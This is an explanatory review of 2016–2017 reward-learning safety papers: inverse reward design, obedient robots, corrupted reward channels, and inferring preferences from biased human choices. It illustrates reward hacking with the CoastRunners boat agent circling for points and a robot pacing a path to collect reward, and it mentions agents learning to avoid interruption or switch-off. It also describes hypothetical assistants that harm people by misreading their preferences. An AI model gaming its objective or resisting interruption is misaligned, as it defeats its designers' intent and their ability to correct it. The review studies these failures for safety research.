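# Four lesser-known AI safety papers at AAAI, IJCAI and NIPS, 2016–2017

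## The four papers and the formal ideas they share

Reward learning is the branch of AI research that studies how machines can work out what a person wants from evidence, because nobody has managed to write down the full goal. It matters for AI safety because a machine that competently pursues a slightly wrong goal can do a lot of damage. In 2016 and 2017, a few papers motivated by this concern passed peer review at general AI conferences. The four that get less attention than the rest share a few formal ideas.

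*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is about how a program can learn what people value from their choices when those people hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. It was presented at AAAI 2016, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Two of the papers appeared at IJCAI 2017, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a robot should carry out an order when the person giving it may have chosen badly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is about agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, and what they can still achieve when some of the rewards they receive are wrong. *Inverse Reward Design*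 (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), presented at the neural information processing conference NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS), studies what a robot should conclude about its designer's real wishes from the reward function the designer wrote. Not all four papers appeared in the main programme of their conference.

Better-known AI safety papers also appeared in these two years. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot works for a person's reward without knowing at the start what it is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid interruption. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot has reason to leave its off switch alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano,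 Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents for Atari games and simulated robots on people's comparisons of short video clips. Some researchers worked on both the lesser-known and the better-known papers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley worked on the obedience and reward-design papers and on two of the better-known ones. Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind each worked on the corrupted-reward paper and one of the better-known ones.

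### A robot in a yard

Suppose a robot has to cross a yard to reach a target. The path around the edge crosses five cells of dirt before reaching the target, and the direct route crosses three cells of grass. The robot has six moves, and the crossing ends when it reaches the target.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard way to describe such a problem. It has a set of states (here, the cells the robot can stand on), a set of actions (a step in any of four directions), transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action (a wheel may slip), and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. An MDP may also have a horizon, like the six moves, or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives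 an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

Both the obedience paper and the reward-design paper assume that the reward is linear. The idea is older: Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), had used it for tasks such as driving, where a person can list the things that matter but has trouble saying how they trade off. A feature vector $\phi$ counts those things along a route, a weight vector $w$ gives the value of each, and the reward of the route is the sum of count times weight:

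$$r = w \cdot \phi$$

In one experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the weights at +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The dirt path in the yard is then worth 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 and the route across the grass is worth 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the best policy follows the path.

### True, proxy and observed reward

Suppose the owner of the yard wants the robot to arrive promptly and stay off the grass. This is the true reward, which the robot does not know. The weights above are a proxy reward, which a designer wrote to try to capture what the owner wants. The proxy works when the robot has six moves but fails when it has thirty, because every dirt cell adds 0.1. A robot that paces the path for 29 moves and steps onto the target on the last one collects 2.9 + 1 = 3.9, while one that goes straight there collects 1.5. The designer missed the error because they tested only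 a short crossing.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this kind of failure reward hacking, in which the agent finds an easy way to score well on the written objective that defeats the intention behind it. The paper distinguishes this from negative side effects, where the objective leaves out something that matters. For example, if the designer never thought of flowers, the proxy gives them a weight of zero. If a fence then blocks the dirt path, the robot crosses three cells of flowers, because that route scores 1 and the route over the grass scores 0.4.

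Observed reward is the number a learning agent receives. It can differ from the true reward even if the designer specified it correctly. For example, if sunlight on a puddle makes the robot's camera mistake wet grass for the target, the robot receives +1 for standing where the true reward is −0.2. If it learns from observed reward, it will learn to stand there.

The standard real case from these years comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. Clark and Amodei had assumed the score would track the informal goal, so they had put the game into an internal benchmark for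 racing. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Researchers have explained the boat's behavior in different but compatible ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read it as a fault in the proxy, since points and winning went together in the settings the designer had in mind but not elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues classify it as corrupted reward, because the observed reward in the loop was high while the true reward was zero. DeepMind (2020) later described it as a case of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal, which can change what the best policy is. To the agent, a badly written reward and a badly transmitted one look the same, because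 in both cases it receives a number that does not match what anyone wanted. The difference matters for the remedy, because a robot can draw conclusions from a written reward's designer and test setting, while a broken sensor may have neither.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

When a reward function is hard to write, one alternative is to infer it from someone's behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds a policy. For example, a robot that sees its owner take a longer dirt path instead of crossing the grass can infer that she would rather not walk on grass.

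Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out in the cooperative paper that a robot that infers from a person's morning routine that she wants coffee should not adopt drinking coffee as its own goal. The robot's objective should remain getting her what she wants, and the inference only identifies what that is.

A deeper difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Doubling every weight leaves the owner's best route unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, so it fits whatever she does. Ng and Russell, and others after them, used a rule of thumb to pick one reward. Later researchers assigned probabilities to the candidate rewards, which required a model of how likely a person with a given reward is to act in a given way.

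### Noisy rationality

Nobody always takes the best option, and a model in which people never err breaks down at the first slip. The usual repair is noisy rationality: a person picks better options with exponentially higher probability. If option $i$ has value $V_i$ and $c$ stands for the person's competence, then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{c V_i}}{\sum_j e^{c V_j}}$$

The two routes across the yard are worth 1.5 and 0.4. With $c = 1$, the exponentials are about 4.48 and 1.49, so the person takes the dirt path with probability 4.48 / 5.97, or 75 percent. The probability is 90 percent with $c = 2$ and 63 percent with $c = 0.5$. At $c = 0$ she is equally likely to take either route, and as $c$ grows, the probability that she takes the better one approaches 1. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the values, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. When the options are first steps rather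 than whole routes, $V$ is the total reward the person expects to collect after taking that step.

The formula came from psychology and statistics. Christiano and colleagues, who used the two-option version to learn from comparisons of video clips, traced it to Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons and to a choice rule due to Luce and Shepard. They likened it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. They also found that it underestimates human error. With $c = 1$ and a gap of 10, the formula gives a chance of about one in 22,000 of a wrong choice, but human raters make some careless errors however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, so the predicted error rate in a two-way choice never falls below 5 percent.

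The notation varies across these papers. Some authors use a parameter that rises with competence, like $c$ above, while others use one that rises with noise, and β can mean either.

| Work | What the person picks | Probability proportional to | A large value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | an action | exp(α × expected utility) | near-perfect choice |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, reward design | a proxy reward to write down | exp(β × true reward it leads to) | a near-perfect designer |
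| Milli and colleagues | an order to give | exp(value of the order / β) | near-random orders |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off switch | whether to let the robot act | exp(value of the outcome / β) | near-random switching |

So a person with a β of 2, the default in Milli and colleagues' experiments, would take the better route across the yard 63 percent of the time. Under the reward-design paper's convention, a person with the same β would take it 90 percent of the time.

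The parameter enters the formula only as a multiplier of the values, so choices alone cannot separate it from the size of the weights. A person with mild preferences who follows them reliably can behave just like a person with strong preferences who follows them less reliably.

### Bayesian inference over rewards

With a model of choice in hand, the robot can treat the reward as an unknown and reason about it by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before it has seen anything; it multiplies each of these by the probability that a person with that reward would have done what this person did; and it rescales the results to add up to one. The outcome is the posterior. In symbols, with $w$ for the weights:

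$$P(w \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid w)\, P(w)$$

Suppose the robot gives even odds to two hypotheses about the owner. Under the first, she has the weights above and takes the dirt path 75 percent of the time. Under the second, she is merely in a hurry, and every cell of either kind subtracts 0.2 from a route's value. The dirt path is then worth 0 and the grass 0.4, so she takes the dirt path 40 percent of the time. Because people choose noisily, one walk along the dirt should move the odds only to about 65 to 35, and a second to 78 to 22.

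Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit this approach to earlier work, in particular to Ramachandran and Amir, who put an explicit prior on rewards in 2007, and to Ziebart and colleagues, whose 2008 method did so indirectly.

A robot with a posterior over reward functions is not necessarily careful. After the first walk, the average value of the dirt path is 0.65 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 0, about 0.98, against 0.4 for the grass under either hypothesis. A robot that maximises expected reward acts on these averages, just as it would if it were certain of a single reward function with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress in the off-switch paper that this equivalence holds only as long as the robot can learn nothing more about the reward. If a person can still correct the robot, the spread of the posterior matters. It also matters if the robot is risk-averse, meaning that it plans for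 unfavourable candidates as well as for the average one.

### Four kinds of imperfect evidence

The owner of the yard can reveal her wishes by crossing it herself while the robot watches, ordering the robot to go left, writing down weights, or installing a sensor that rewards the robot as it moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that even a written reward function is only an observation about what its designer wants, and that interpreting it requires its own model of how people write reward functions. Choices, orders, written rewards and reward signals are all imperfect evidence of what a person wants. Each of the four papers studies one of these kinds of evidence, and they differ most in the kind of error they allow for.

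Evans and colleagues thought random noise was the wrong model for human choices. If a robot's owner cuts across the grass every morning because she is late, and regrets it every evening, she is making the same mistake each time, and a robot that treats all mistakes as random noise will conclude that she likes walking on grass. Milli and colleagues still modelled a person's orders as noisily rational, but examined what happens when the robot assumes the wrong amount of noise or does not know about something the person cares about. The reward-design paper applies the noise to the designer's choice of weights, and by its own account uses a simple model of error that leaves out systematic bias. Everitt and colleagues did not model a person's choices. In their model, a corruption function turns the true reward of each state into the observed one, and the errors need not cancel out.

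If the owner's lapses are random, they cancel out, and a robot that watches her for long enough will work out the right answer despite them. But if they are systematic and the robot treats them as random, more watching can make it more confident in the wrong answer. Statisticians call this misspecification, a mismatch between the model used for inference and the process that produced the evidence.

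## Learning preferences from biased and mistaken choices

Evans and colleagues begin with a person who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes she could quit. Like the owner who cuts across the grass whenever she is late, she repeats the same mistake, so a model that treats mistakes as random noise gives the wrong account of her preferences. Suppose she smokes on 95 days out of 100. Under noisy rationality with a competence of 1, the best fit makes smoking worth 2.94 more to her than not smoking, because the natural logarithm of 95/5 is 2.94. The fitted model matches how often she smokes but ranks her two options in the wrong order. Checking it only against her behaviour would not reveal the error, and an assistant that acted on it would keep her supplied with cigarettes.

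The paper replaces the random noise with a model of what causes a person's errors, then infers the errors and preferences together. It covers false beliefs about the world and time inconsistency, the tendency to abandon a plan even though nothing has changed. Evans had developed models of both in his 2015 MIT doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. The work also had a safety motive. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project report for the Future of Life Institute, lists a recommended grant of $227,212 and the longer-term question of whether an AI could learn all of human values this way.

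### Hyperbolic discounting

People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Hyperbolic discounting is a model of this in which a reward at delay $d$ has the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets how steeply the person discounts. With $k = 1$, a reward one day away has a weight of 1/2, one four days away 1/5 and one five days away 1/6. So the first day of waiting takes away half of the value, while the fifth takes away only a sixth of what is left. Under exponential discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, every extra day takes away the same fraction.

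The hyperbolic curve is steep at first and flat later, so preferences can reverse as time passes. In Evans and colleagues' example, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

The same thing can happen on a walk. Suppose someone values a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut shop at 6, each step takes one unit of time, and $k = 1$. She starts five steps from the café and three from the donut shop, and her path to the café passes the donut shop.

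| Position | Café | Donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 steps away, 10/6 = 1.67 | 3 steps away, 6/4 = 1.5 |
| One step later | 4 steps away, 10/5 = 2 | 2 steps away, 6/3 = 2 |
| Two steps later | 3 steps away, 10/4 = 2.5 | 1 step away, 6/2 = 3 |

She sets out for the café, is indifferent after one step, and wants the donut after two, though she has learned nothing new on the way. An exponential discounter would never switch on this walk, because the café is always two steps farther away than the donut shop, and those two steps always reduce the café's value to her by the same fraction. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, restate an older theorem that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

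Her choice also depends on how strongly she discounts. With these values, she prefers the café at the start whatever $k$ is. Two steps later, she prefers the donut only if $k$ is above 0.5, and with a lower $k$ she walks past the shop.

### Naive and Sophisticated agents

How someone plans depends on both her discount curve and what she expects herself to do later. Evans and colleagues took the distinction between Naive and Sophisticated agents from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. A Naive agent assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now, while a Sophisticated agent correctly predicts her future choices, including the ones she would rather not make.

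The paper illustrates Naive and Sophisticated agents with a gridworld, a map on which an agent moves one square at a time. It has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest route to the café, but it brings her close to the farther donut shop and she goes in. Her route makes little sense whichever place she prefers, since she could have gone to the nearer donut shop or kept walking to the café. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated. She foresees that she would stop for a donut on Alice's route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop. If that longer route didn't exist, Beth would go straight to the nearer donut shop, unless she valued the café enough to be sure of resisting the donuts.

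The numbers in the table don't fully explain Beth's detour. Suppose it takes seven steps. The café is then worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her at the start, less than the 1.5 she gets by taking the route that tempts her, so she would settle for the donut. Raising the café's value doesn't help, because it would have to be more than 12 to justify the detour, and above 12 the donut no longer tempts her.

In the paper, each restaurant has an immediate utility (or reward), which the agent receives on arrival, and a delayed one, which she receives a step later. A restaurant can therefore be tempting at close range and regrettable soon after. Suppose the donut gives 8 on arrival and −4 one step later. Its discounted value is 8/4 − 4/5 = 1.2 from the start and 8/2 − 4/3 = 2.67 from one step away, which beats the café's 2.5. Alice still sets out for the café and ends up with a donut. Beth compares the 1.2 she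 would get on the short route with the 1.25 she would get from the café on the long route, and takes the long route.

Formally, the two agents differ in one term. Each chooses an action $a$ in state $s$ by noisy rationality, with a parameter $\alpha$ that plays the part of competence:

$$C(a; s, d) \propto e^{\alpha\, \mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]}$$

The expected utility of an action is its own utility, discounted for its delay, plus the expected utility of whatever comes next:

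$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\, U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

To compute the last term, the agent has to predict her own next action $a'$. The Naive agent draws her prediction from $C(s', d+1)$, as if her future self will still measure delays from today. The Sophisticated agent draws it from $C(s', 0)$, because the delay will be zero when she chooses. Both agents discount the consequences by their delay from the present, and they differ only in how they predict $a'$.

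This example reuses the simpler numbers from the table, with $\alpha = 10$. At the start, Alice predicts what she will do two steps later, when the donut shop is one step away. She compares the café at 1.67 with the donut at 1.5 and expects to walk on with a probability of about 84 percent. When she gets there, the café is at 2.5 and the donut at 3, and she goes into the donut shop with a probability of about 99 percent. A Sophisticated agent would have predicted that 99 percent from the start.

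Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute agent, who makes a plan at the start and sticks to it even when she no longer likes it. In their example, before discounting, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising afterwards is worth −16, and the benefit that follows is worth 30. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, a Naive one buys it and goes home, and a Sophisticated one never buys it. The 2016 model has no resolute type, and its agents either do not discount, or discount and are Naive or Sophisticated.

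### False beliefs

Beth's detour leads past the noodle shop, so she may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and gone on to the café. An observer who sees only her path cannot rule this out.

To allow for such mistakes, Evans and colleagues gave each agent beliefs, in the form of a probability for each way the world might be. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when she sees something new, such as a sign on a door, and plans by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by her current beliefs. Researchers had already studied how to infer the preferences of people with false beliefs, but this work was new in combining false beliefs with other errors.

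The observer now has to infer both what Beth wants and what she believes, and each affects what he can conclude about the other. If Beth was nearly sure the noodle shop was open, her path makes most sense if she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her path is equally likely whether she loves noodles or hates them, so the observer learns nothing about her taste for them.

### Inferring everything at once

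The model describes an agent by a set of five components, $\theta$: her beliefs $p(s)$, her utilities $U$, her type $Y$ (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), her discount rate $k$ and her noise parameter $\alpha$. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer all five jointly from a sequence of actions. The prior treats the components as independent and every value within a bounded range as equally likely.

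The answer is a set of combinations rather than a best guess for each component. Suppose an observer sees Alice's path, knows that a donut is worth 6 to her with no delayed cost, and assumes no noise. If $k = 1$, the café must be worth more than 9, or she would not have set out for it, and less than 12, or she would not have stopped for the donut. The range is 8.4 to 10 if $k = 0.5$, and 9.4 to 14 if $k = 2$. If $k = 0$, no value fits, because someone who does not discount has no reason to change her mind.

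Evans and colleagues' program reached the same kind of conclusions. From Alice's path, it inferred that either her choices were very noisy or she was Naive. If she was Naive, she had to value the café more than the donut shop, but not too much more. When it explained Beth's detour as avoiding temptation, it inferred that her discount rate and the value she placed on the café had to be in balance. If she valued the café little, she would have gone straight to a donut shop whatever her discount rate, and if she valued it a great deal, she could have taken the short route without giving in to temptation.

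Alice ate a donut, and a program that assumed only noisy rationality would count this as evidence that she prefers donuts. In the 2016 model, the same meal can be evidence that she prefers the café, because a Naive donut-lover would have had no reason to walk that way.

### Agents as programs

Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that two of them, Goodman and Stuhlmüller, had designed. A probabilistic program is one that can make random draws. WebPPL can work backwards from a program's output to compute how probable each possible input is. Here the output is a path across the map and the input is the person's $\theta$.

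The code for an agent consists of two short functions. The first chooses an action by giving every action the same weight and then multiplying each weight by $e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}}$, where EU is the action's expected utility. It gets this value from the second function, which looks up the discounted utility of the action and simulates the next state. The second function then calls the first to predict the agent's next action, and calls itself to value what follows. The two functions call each other until the walk ends. The code in the paper is for the Naive agent, because it passes a delay of $d+1$ to the call that predicts the next action. Changing this delay to 0 makes the agent Sophisticated.

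Writing agents this way keeps the bias separate from the inference, so a researcher can study another kind of poor planning by rewriting a few lines of the agent. The language handles the inference as before.

For the inference, Evans and colleagues restricted utilities, beliefs, $k$ and $\alpha$ to a grid of values and had the program go through every combination. It used dynamic programming, storing the solutions to smaller planning problems and reusing them. The resulting posterior is exact for the grid, but a grid only approximates a continuous range. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Ten values for each of six unknowns give a million combinations, and for each combination the program has to work out how the person it describes would plan.

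### Three experiments with people

Evans and colleagues argued that people make inferences like these all the time, so they compared their program with human judges. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them the same maps and paths.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice's path, the explanations were that the donut tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the café was too far. For Beth's, they were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she liked the walk, and that she meant to try the noodles. Temptation got the highest average rating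 for Alice's path, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's.

This shows that people find temptation a natural explanation once they know what the walker likes and that she is not confused. But the design favored this answer, because the earlier walks suggested that she preferred the café, the instructions ruled out ignorance, and the participants chose from a list that already contained temptation. The list did, however, come from a pilot study in which people explained the same paths in their own words, and its four explanations were among the most common.

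In the second experiment, participants saw a single path, with no earlier walks and no assurance that the walker knew the facts, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. The map for Beth's path now showed the noodle shop as closed, and the two donut shops on Alice's map could differ in quality. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: false belief, preference, temptation (or avoiding it) and other. They matched the first three to conditions in the model.

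| Explanation | Condition in the model |
|---|---|
| The walker did not know that the nearer donut shop was open | She gives it less than a 0.15 chance of being open |
| The walker thought that the noodle shop was open | She gives it more than a 0.85 chance of being open |
| The walker likes the farther donut shop better | Its utility is higher than the nearer one's |
| The walker gave in to temptation, or avoided it | She is Naive, or Sophisticated |

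Both the participants and the model ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above time inconsistency as explanations. Evans and colleagues explained that even a Naive person would take Alice's path only if her utilities fell in a narrow range. In the worked example above, the café had to be worth between 9 and 12, and a prior spread evenly from 0 to 20 puts only 15 percent of its weight in that range. Believing that the nearer donut shop is closed would produce the same path under many more combinations of utilities, so it is the better explanation unless something rules it out.

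Evans and colleagues reported that, for both paths, the model's three highest-scoring explanations matched people's. There were only four categories, so this means only that "other" came last in both rankings. The small number of answers in "other" may be more informative, since it suggests that the model's components cover most of what people say about such a walk.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker on three occasions and judged whether she preferred the café or the donut shop. She chose donuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café occasion. On one of the donut occasions the map showed a closed road, which fits the case of a Sophisticated agent with no safe way round. Counting meals alone suggests that she preferred donuts. A version of the model without time inconsistency gave the same result, and could explain the detour only as noise. The full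 model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and this rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices. Of the participants, 54 percent judged that she preferred the café.

Of the 50 people, 27 (54 percent) agreed with the model, which Evans and colleagues counted as a majority. They report a margin of ±7 points as a 95 percent interval, but 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of this size. The usual 95 percent interval would be about ±14 points, or from 40 to 68 percent. If all 50 had chosen by tossing a coin, 27 or more would have picked the café about a third of the time.

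The 54 and 59 percent figures also measure different things, so their closeness means less than it seems to. The 54 percent is the share of participants who said the café, while the 59 percent is how confident one reasoner should be in that answer. If all 50 participants had reasoned exactly like the model and named the likelier option, they would all have said the café. The two figures should match only if people give each answer with a probability close to their confidence in it. The result is evidence against the idea that everyone judges preferences by counting choices, since nearly all the participants would then have said donuts. It does not show whether those who said the café had followed the reasoning about temptation or had guessed.

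### Human judgement as the standard

All three experiments test whether the program agrees with onlookers. They can't test whether it is right about the person it watches, because the walkers were invented. According to Kumar's report, the researchers treated human inferences as a "gold standard", at least for simple everyday situations, because preference-learning algorithms were still so primitive. The paper similarly argues that people are practised at reading one another's preferences in simple and familiar settings.

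Matching onlookers' inferences seems a reasonable test for a walk past a donut shop, but it is weaker where the method would be most useful. If onlookers tend to see temptation where there is none, a program that matches them will make the same mistake. In an unfamiliar setting, they may have no reliable intuition to match. The grant proposal included plans to run the algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgements about their preferences, which for the smoker would mean asking her whether she wants to quit. The 2016 paper did neither. Evans and colleagues wrote that further work should prioritize more realistic domains and a measure of success other than human inferences.

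The small maps also limit the conclusions because the researchers designed the donut shops and the detour so that a biased walker and an unbiased one would take different paths. Everyday choices aren't designed to reveal bias, and the paper does not estimate how often biased and unbiased people would behave alike. It does show that a program can in principle infer preferences from biased choices, and that leaving out the bias can reverse the answer even in a very simple case.

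### Other biases in the same framework

The team soon applied the method to other errors in a late 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. One example, which Evans and colleagues also used in their conference talk, is about procrastination. You can promise a friend comments on a paper that she will submit in eight days. Writing them lowers your utility by 1, once, and you then gain $R$ for each day that remains. Someone who does not discount will either do the work without delay, if six days of $R$ add up to more than 1, or never promise.

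A Naive discounter can keep putting off work that is worth doing. Suppose $R$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 1. The work would bring her 3 in total for a cost of 1. But each day, waiting until tomorrow reduces the cost she perceives from 1 to 0.5 and loses her only one day's benefit, which she discounts to 0.25. So she promises, plans to start tomorrow, and never does. Given seven days of inaction, a program that assumes no discounting infers that she hardly cares about her friend and that her choices are very noisy, since someone who hardly cared would not otherwise have promised. A program that allows for discounting also lowers its estimate of $R$, but by less, because a high discount rate can account for part of the delay.

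Another example is a hiker who climbs the more spectacular of two peaks despite a small risk of death. If the program assumes that he weighed the risk correctly, it will conclude that he values the view enormously. But he may have judged the climb by imagining a few ways it could go, none of which included a fatal accident. The team also modelled myopia, in which a person ignores everything beyond a certain time. According to Kumar, they showed that an algorithm that assumes optimal choice can make arbitrarily large mistakes in such scenarios.

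The framework can include many biases, but a researcher has to think of each one and specify it. If a bias is left out, the program treats its effects as noise or as a preference, as it did with the smoker. Researchers are still adding to the list. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, inferred the limits of an agent's memory from its actions, again in a simulated navigation task. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, considered people who are still learning how to get what they want. They still describe the assumption of near-optimal behaviour as a big limitation of inverse reinforcement learning. A longer list can also make preferences harder to infer, because each added bias is another possible explanation for the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that watching a hyperbolic discounter is generally not enough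 to identify which policy would be best for her.

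## Whether preferences can be told apart from biases

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible biases by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can happen when the list is wrong. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant that acted on this inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

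Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavioural data is enough for a program to learn a person's biases together with her preferences. If they are right, dropping the list and learning the biases from such data would not solve the problem.

### Many explanations for one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. It only has to explain the policy as the result of her reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of her rationality and all of her biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

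For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. One such planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Suppose a person always chooses tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least four explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward | What a helpful robot would bring |
|---|---|---|
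| Picks the drink with the highest reward | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea |
| Picks the drink with the lowest reward | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Coffee |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Either |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Coffee |

The last row describes someone who would enjoy coffee more but orders tea out of habit. All four explanations predict tea with certainty, so by Bayes' rule, seeing the person order tea does not change the prior odds between the explanations.

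Offering her other drinks doesn't separate the top two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann define the anti-rational planner $-p$ as treating any reward the way $p$ would treat its negative. Applying $-p$ to $-R$ therefore gives the same policy as applying $p$ to $R$, in every environment and for every menu.

The 2016 model has the same symmetry. Its choice probabilities depend on the noise parameter $\alpha$ multiplied by expected utility, so reversing the sign of both leaves the probabilities unchanged. Evans and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring $\alpha$ to be zero or greater, which rules out anti-rational people. This restriction is sensible, but they assumed it rather than inferring it from people's choices.

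The planner–reward ambiguity can reverse the order of preferences, and observing behaviour in more environments may not remove it. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. A robot that gets only the scale of the rewards wrong still does the right thing, and other ambiguities disappear once the observer sees optimal behaviour in enough different environments.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

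When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description.

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward can recover the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
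2. Three uninformative pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The last is the greedy pair with both signs reversed.
3. Reversing both signs of any pair adds almost nothing to its length, so the intended explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.
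4. The intended explanation is probably more complex than the uninformative ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail.

The greedy pair happens to give the sensible answer for a single choice between two drinks. But suppose the tea drinker has a cup every night, sleeps badly and tells her friends she wishes she could cut down. Most people would say she values her sleep and gives in to temptation. The greedy pair gives her a reward of 1 for every cup and another for every complaint, so it fits everything she does without treating any of it as a mistake. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. If the temptation account took 20 more bits, it would start at odds of about a million to one against, and watching her would never improve them.

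The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. Anchoring is a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. A full account of a person's biases would have to include how strong this effect is for her and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and one person may change her mind about it, so settling on one account adds information that her policy does not contain.

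Even if the conjecture is false, the third step still leaves the intended explanation tied with its exact opposite. The whole argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an ordinary language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone does not remove it either, because the greedy planner is already about as simple as a planner can be.

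### Assumptions and other evidence that could break the tie

People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, as the onlookers in the café experiments did about temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A program could have them too. For example, a program that assumes people usually choose what is good for them will bring the tea drinker tea.

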